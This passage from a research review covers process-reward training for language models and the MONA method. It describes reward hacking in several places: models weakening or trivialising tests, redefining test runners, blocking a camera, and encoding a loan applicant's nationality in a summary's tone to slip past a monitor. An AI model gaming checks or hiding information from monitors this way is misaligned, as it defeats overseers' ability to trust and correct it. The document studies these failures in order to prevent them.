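where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. If the bonus has strength $\lambda$, subtracting a fixed $\mu$ from the wrong answers adds $\lambda\mu\,\nabla_\theta p$ to the expected gradient. The policy learns as if a correct answer earned an additional $\lambda\mu$. Centering works at least partly by making the outcome reward stronger relative to the step scores.

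On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.9% with centering and 67.8% without it. DAPO, an outcome-only variant of GRPO used as the control, scored 68.4%, also with eight answers per problem, and 69.7% with 16.

### Shifting step weights by the outcome

Ding and colleagues, who saw training on process rewards alone collapse, add the outcome back in their method PRPO. It cuts each answer at up to five points where the model was especially uncertain about the next token, which avoids relying on markers such as "Step 1". Each segment's score $r$ becomes a weight after a fixed normalization, and the answer's outcome then shifts all its weights together:

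$$A_t=\frac{r-0.5}{0.289}+\big(R-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big).$$

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a correct answer earns $+1$, a wrong one earns $-1$, and half the group is correct. A segment scoring 0.9 then gets a weight of $+2.4$ in a correct answer and $+0.4$ in a wrong one, while a segment scoring 0.2 gets $0.0$ and $-2.0$.

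Unlike GRPO, PRPO can reward a good segment of a failed answer. It can also reinforce an entire answer that is fluent but wrong. If every segment scores 0.9, each gets $+0.4$. Centering is designed to limit this problem.

The method's accuracy depended on where the answers were cut and how the mean and standard deviation were set. Ding and colleagues reached 64.4% on MATH-500 with cuts at uncertain tokens, 29.8% with segments of equal length, and 2.4% with cuts at random points. DeepSeek's objection, that steps are hard to define clearly, applies here. When Ding and colleagues took the mean and standard deviation from each batch instead of using the constants, accuracy peaked at 64.0% but dropped to almost zero from the sixth pass through the data.

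### Crediting the sound beginning of a failed answer

VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses a process reward model's scores only to find the first mistake, because that is what benchmarks for these models mostly test. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the mistake. VPPO gives a reward of 1 at the end of a correct answer, or 0.5 at the end of the last step before the mistake in a wrong one.

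In the failed three-step example, the steps have 40, 60 and 20 tokens and the mistake is in step 2. Suppose seven of the eight answers in a group fail this way and one is correct. Each failed answer has an average token credit of $0.5\times40/120=0.17$ and the correct answer has 1, so the group's average is 0.27. Subtracting this average from each token's credit leaves $+0.23$ for the good first step, $-0.27$ for the other two steps, and $+0.73$ for the correct answer. With outcome rewards alone, the first step would get $-0.13$, the same as the rest of the failed answer. If all eight answers fail this way, the first step still gets $+0.33$ and the other steps get $-0.17$.

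At first the policy learned to split its work into many small steps, so that more of the text came before the mistake. The trainers responded by withholding credit from as many tokens at the end of the correct text as there are in the problem statement. In the example, if the problem has 30 tokens, only the first 10 tokens of step 1 earn credit.

The bonus also changes the goal of training. A policy that always starts well but never finishes earns 0.5 on average, more than one that solves 40% of the problems and goes wrong immediately on the rest. The effect is probably mild in practice, because 88% of 3,000 failed answers contained at least one correct step before the mistake. Most failures would therefore earn the same 0.5, and the bonus would act much like a constant.

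The paper offers evidence that the sound beginnings are valuable. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 of its attempts, but at least one continuation from a sound beginning succeeded. But the comparison is uneven because the model made 32 continuations from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem. It might also have solved some of these problems if it had made many more ordinary attempts.

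### Results against outcome-only training

The table compares each of the five methods with outcome-only training in the same study. For PROF, it shows the version that picks wrong answers at random. "Blended" means the trainer simply added a score for the whole answer to the outcome reward. For PROGRS, this is the version without centering. All numbers are percentages.

| Method | Policy | Test | Outcome only | Blended | Method |
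|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average of 5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of 5 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| PROF | Llama-3.2-3B | Average of 5 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average of 6 | 24.8 | – | 27.8 |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of 6 | 42.0 | – | 43.6 |
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| PRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 61.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 |
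| PRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of 8 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| VPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | Average of 8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B | Average of 8 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Every method beat its control, usually by one to three points. Blending did worse than outcome rewards in seven of nine comparisons. Both exceptions come from Ding and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model still did worse with blending on AIME 2024 when it had many attempts at each problem. Averaged over budgets of 8 to 128 attempts, it solved 38.0% of problems at least once with blending and 53.3% with GRPO. The combined reward of Cheng and colleagues, which did better than rewarding answers alone, used the lowest step score instead of the average.

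The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks because all five used the same process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, or a version of it, and all but one of the policies in the table belong to the Qwen family. The exception is Llama, on which PROF's other version scored 22.7%, below outcome-only GRPO, although the same version scored 51.7% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Step scores may therefore work best when the scorer's training data resemble the policy's output.

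For the smallest policies, the scorer is also much larger than the policy and is trained on labels that the control never uses. Part of the gain may come from this extra information, as in distillation. The control has no equivalent source of information in any of the tabulated comparisons.

Several of the differences are small compared with the noise. On 500 problems, an accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 2 points, so PRPO's 3.2-point lead over GRPO is suggestive at best. Its 0.4-point lead over blending amounts to two problems. Ding and colleagues also chose a separate stopping point for each method. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO model comes from the second pass through the data and the PRPO model from the eighth.

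VeriGate's reported gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so a small absolute gain on a hard test counts heavily. At 7 billion parameters, the improvement from 6.67% to 10% on AIME counts as a 50% gain but amounts to one more problem solved out of 30. Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only method that corrects a bias in GRPO, averaged 26.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.2 points behind VeriGate, and scored higher on MATH-500 (44.4% against 41.6%).

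PROGRS has the largest gain, and the paper reports a spread of less than a point over ten runs on MATH-500. It doesn't specify whether those runs include separately trained models. The advantage was less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS was best on MATH-500 and two other tests, but on AMC 2023 it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for an outcome-only run.

The methods also differ in how much time and computation they require. VPPO added about 10% to the time per update. With PRPO, an update took 81 seconds instead of 47, and the scorer ran on eight additional GPUs. The PROGRS paper counts the answers sampled but not the computation for scoring them. Ye and colleagues compared methods using equal total computation for sampling, training and scoring, and PROF still led by almost 2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model.

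The tests are also a poor guide to results with stronger models. Qwen3-4B already scored 88.5% on MATH-500 after ordinary GRPO, which leaves little room for improvement. The harder competition sets have only 30 or 40 problems each, and none of the policies in the table has more than 8 billion parameters.

### Rewards from an exact checker

A program can check each step of a formal proof exactly. In Lean, a language for such proofs, the steps are commands called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) derives step rewards from Lean's error messages. In a complete proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and everything from the error onward gets another, because later tactics build on an invalid proof.

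Every token receives the usual GRPO weight for the outcome. The trainer also subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the weight of the tactic's first token. Kim and Yun tried summing the scores to the end of the proof instead, but training became unstable.

One experiment tested STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in Lean. With 32 attempts per problem, the model proved 57.1% after training with tactic rewards and 55.7% after training with outcome rewards alone. The error bars are close to 1 point, so the 1.4-point difference is not conclusive. The outcome-only run is also a weak control, because the model had already proved 55.9% before either kind of training.

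The other results also suggest that tactic rewards help, but they are not conclusive. With 64 attempts, tactic rewards raised the original model's score from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, they raised it from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but left it at about 19% with 64. A second prover improved by 0.6 to 1.4 points across the same settings.

The gains from step rewards in formal proof are about as small as those with learned scorers, although formal proof should in theory suit step rewards well. One likely reason is that Lean checks only validity, so in a failed proof a valid but pointless tactic gets the same score as a crucial one. Kim and Yun relate their scores to the chance that a partial proof can still be completed, but Lean's error messages do not measure that chance.

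### What laboratories disclose

DeepSeek's decision was typical of its time. Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading models relied mainly on checkable outcome rewards and that their developers had not shown meaningful progress with dense rewards.

Most published accounts of large training runs since then fit this description. For example, Kimi-Researcher and the terminal agent in *T1* both learned from outcome rewards. Dense scores have spread in another form, on-policy distillation, which doesn't require defining a step or training a separate scorer. The companies with the strongest closed models disclose too little about their training rewards for outsiders to tell whether they also score individual steps.

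## Rewarding each step without credit from later steps

Thinking Machines Lab's implementation of on-policy distillation weights each token only by its own reward. A trainer can do the same with any step reward. This usually makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but it also changes what the model learns to do. Some safety researchers want that change for its own sake.

### What the update leaves out

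Own-reward weighting keeps only the first term of the reward-to-go:

$$g_{\text{own}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;r_t\Big].$$

An action can affect later rewards only by changing the states that follow it, and the trainer has dropped those rewards from its weight.

The formula treats all later rewards the same, whether they come from good preparation or from a hack. Suppose a coding agent chooses a first action, then writes a program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. The last column adds an overseer's rating of how useful the first action looks. The numbers are made up.

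| First action | Later reward | Reward-to-go | Own reward | Own reward plus rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Start writing code | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Weaken the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Reward-to-go favors weakening the tests. If each step is trained only on its own reward, the model has no reason to prefer any of the three options. The overseer's rating restores the incentive to read the documentation. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the hack, as long as weakening the tests looks less useful than the alternatives.

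The model can still learn to exploit weak tests it encounters, because doing so earns a reward at that later step. The trainer also has to keep predicted rewards out of the weights on each step's gradient. Generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda=0$ looks similar to own-reward weighting, but it adds the predicted value of the next state, so each step again gets credit for expected later rewards.

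### The safety argument

Uesato and colleagues discussed these incentives in 2022, alongside their experiments on word problems. They imagine an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If it learns from total user satisfaction, it may learn to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If it learns only from ratings of individual actions, a later change in preferences doesn't affect the reward of the action that caused it. Developers could instead penalize manipulation, but only when they detect it.

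In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue more broadly for what they call process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps instead of the final results. They describe this as "safety by construction".

Overseers can judge steps they understand. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Some tasks are easier to judge by outcomes. Uesato and colleagues note that a chip layout can be optimized using only its power consumption and area, while judging the design process takes detailed expert knowledge.

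The argument also assumes that this training doesn't reinforce multi-step plans the overseer did not intend. This is the best supported premise, because it follows from the gradient formula as long as the step rewards don't depend on later outcomes. A model might still pursue such a plan because of goals it acquired before this training.

Finally, the method demands a lot of the overseer, whose foresight has to supply the planning that training on outcomes would otherwise provide. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a business adviser that learns from what looks good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand, instead of from profits afterwards. This would also work for decisions whose results take decades to arrive.

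Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure toward outcome-based training, because training a whole system on its results nearly always improves whatever metric its developers track. Large training runs have since relied mostly on outcome rewards. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that "process supervision" now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing their sum. The safety argument does not apply to that kind of training.

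### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that includes Lindner, turned the argument into a training method in *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The policy should choose the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the task's immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. To implement this with a policy gradient, the trainer cuts each trajectory into one-step episodes and updates the policy as usual.

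The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action, so it cannot come from rollouts, as the step rewards in *Math-Shepherd* do. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, learns two-step tasks. Both methods use the same step rewards in these two environments, so they differ only in whether the second step's reward also counts towards the first.

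In the coding task, the model writes ten tests and then a program. A judge model scores whether the tests are correct but is not told to check how much they cover. The program earns the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length. After about 500 updates, ordinary training produced a model that answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, which used a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model simply sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

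The reward for tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes all of the trivial tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training gives trivial tests a weight of $0.09+1=1.09$ and thorough tests a weight of $0.09+0.7=0.79$. MONA gives both a weight of 0.09, so it neither rewards nor discourages the hack of writing trivial tests.

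Filan raised this problem in the interview. Lindner replied that the judge probably rated more comprehensive tests higher, even though its instructions covered only correctness. He added that the team had not tested a reward for correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore depend partly on which tests the judge rates highly and on the kind of tests the model wrote before training.

In the second environment, the model summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it while seeing only the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right decision and $-1$ for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary.

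MONA reached roughly this limit. Ordinary training exceeded it while almost never triggering the monitor, because the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

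Rewarding or penalizing a model's written reasoning can make it less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. In this experiment, however, the penalty for mentioning nationality probably didn't cause the ordinary model to hide that information in the tone. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

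The third environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can earn 2 by first blocking the camera with a box. The approval comes from the expected future reward of a policy that pushes in exactly one box. An agent that optimized one step ahead learned the intended behavior, while agents that optimized much further ahead learned to block the camera.

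Adding random errors to the approval did less harm than Lindner had expected. With these errors, the agent had to optimize further ahead to complete the task, but Lindner recalls that horizons of about 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behavior. In another test, the agent started with a policy that always hacked. Training with MONA replaced this policy with the intended behavior in about as many updates as learning from scratch, so the method can also remove a hack the agent has already learned.

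This approval came from a policy that already solved the task, so the agent could have learned just as well by imitating it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from learned classifiers instead. In the original team's released data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behavior in 99.9%. Heath's best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but it produced the intended behavior in only 11.9% of cases.

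Those runs were short, with at most 3,072 environment steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has learned so little may not have learned to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence. The classifiers also learned to predict which behavior was a hack, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't tell.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and fix hacks before they caused serious harm. Hacking has since become a more visible problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test in which asking a model not to reward hack lowered its hacking rate only from 80% to 70%. Such results strengthen the case for MONA only to the extent that the hacks take several steps.

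### What the overseer cannot foresee

The main drawback of MONA is that a model cannot learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see why the strategy is good. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. That move looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be brilliant.

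Filan, who follows computer Go, was less pessimistic because commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it, and strong players with time to analyze it might have approved. Lindner also argued that evaluating an idea is often much easier than having it, so the model could still become much better than its overseer. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program using a good amateur's judgments as the approval signal, then measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

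Some theory supports this hope. If the approval is the exact value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert's. In the earlier task with states $b$ and $c$, the prover earns 0 and the best policy earns 1. When the approval is the prover's values, MONA goes to $c$, finishes well and earns 2/3.

The loss could be larger for agents on long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the gains from multi-turn training came mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not from consistently better individual actions. Those skills may be harder to learn without credit from later steps, although an overseer could approve each good recovery as it happens.

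### When approval depends on outcomes

A trainer could recover the lost performance by basing the approval on later outcomes, but this brings back the hacks. If the approval equals the expected reward from all later steps under the current policy, $r^I+r^A$ is the action value $Q^\pi$, and MONA becomes an ordinary policy gradient.

Even when the reward for a step depends only partly on later steps, the model can learn to influence those steps. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval for each summary depended on how good that decision was. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to base its decision on the applicant's nationality.

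Outcomes can also influence step rewards through the overseer's predictions. Filan describes a 2020 argument by the researcher Richard Ngo about an AI that writes a book. An overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it will sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda. The danger is greatest when the overseer correctly predicts a good result but not the harmful way it comes about, because an overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve and one who foresees both will object.

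Lindner agreed that this could happen but considered it unlikely for a person thinking a plan through. It is more likely with a prediction market, where traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. Lindner said they have no general solution for designing the approval.

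### Hacks within a step and the length of a step

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected output for each test, and the researchers used the length penalty to discourage this. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the model redefined the function that runs the tests, which also takes only one answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy one reply at a time, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model, for example by asking several questions at once. Training over whole conversations produced some of the same tricks.

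Farquhar and colleagues reply that hacks within a step are often easier to detect and prevent, since a single step gives the model fewer ways to deceive the overseer. This depends on how much a step contains. If an agent works for a day before anyone reviews it, a single step has room for a long and complicated hack. Very short steps are easier to review, but the overseer then has to supply more of the planning. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or start a plan that people couldn't undo. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* also describes isolating the AI while it thinks as essential, and describes the approach as unlikely to solve safety completely.

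A trainer can also keep the steps short and count rewards from the next few steps. In the grid, the trainer could safely count rewards from more steps when a hack required more boxes to block the camera. In practice, however, the trainer won't know how many steps a hack takes.

Looking further ahead usually earns more reward and makes hacking more likely, but neither is guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. The rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one.

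| Steps counted | Total on the upper path | Total on the lower path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step or all three takes the upper path, while one that counts two takes the lower path and ends up with −91. Similarly, even one-step training can reinforce the setup for a hack if that setup happens to earn a high reward right away, and the model can exploit it later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than optimizing for the hack directly, but Lindner said they found no satisfactory assumptions that would give MONA a strong guarantee.
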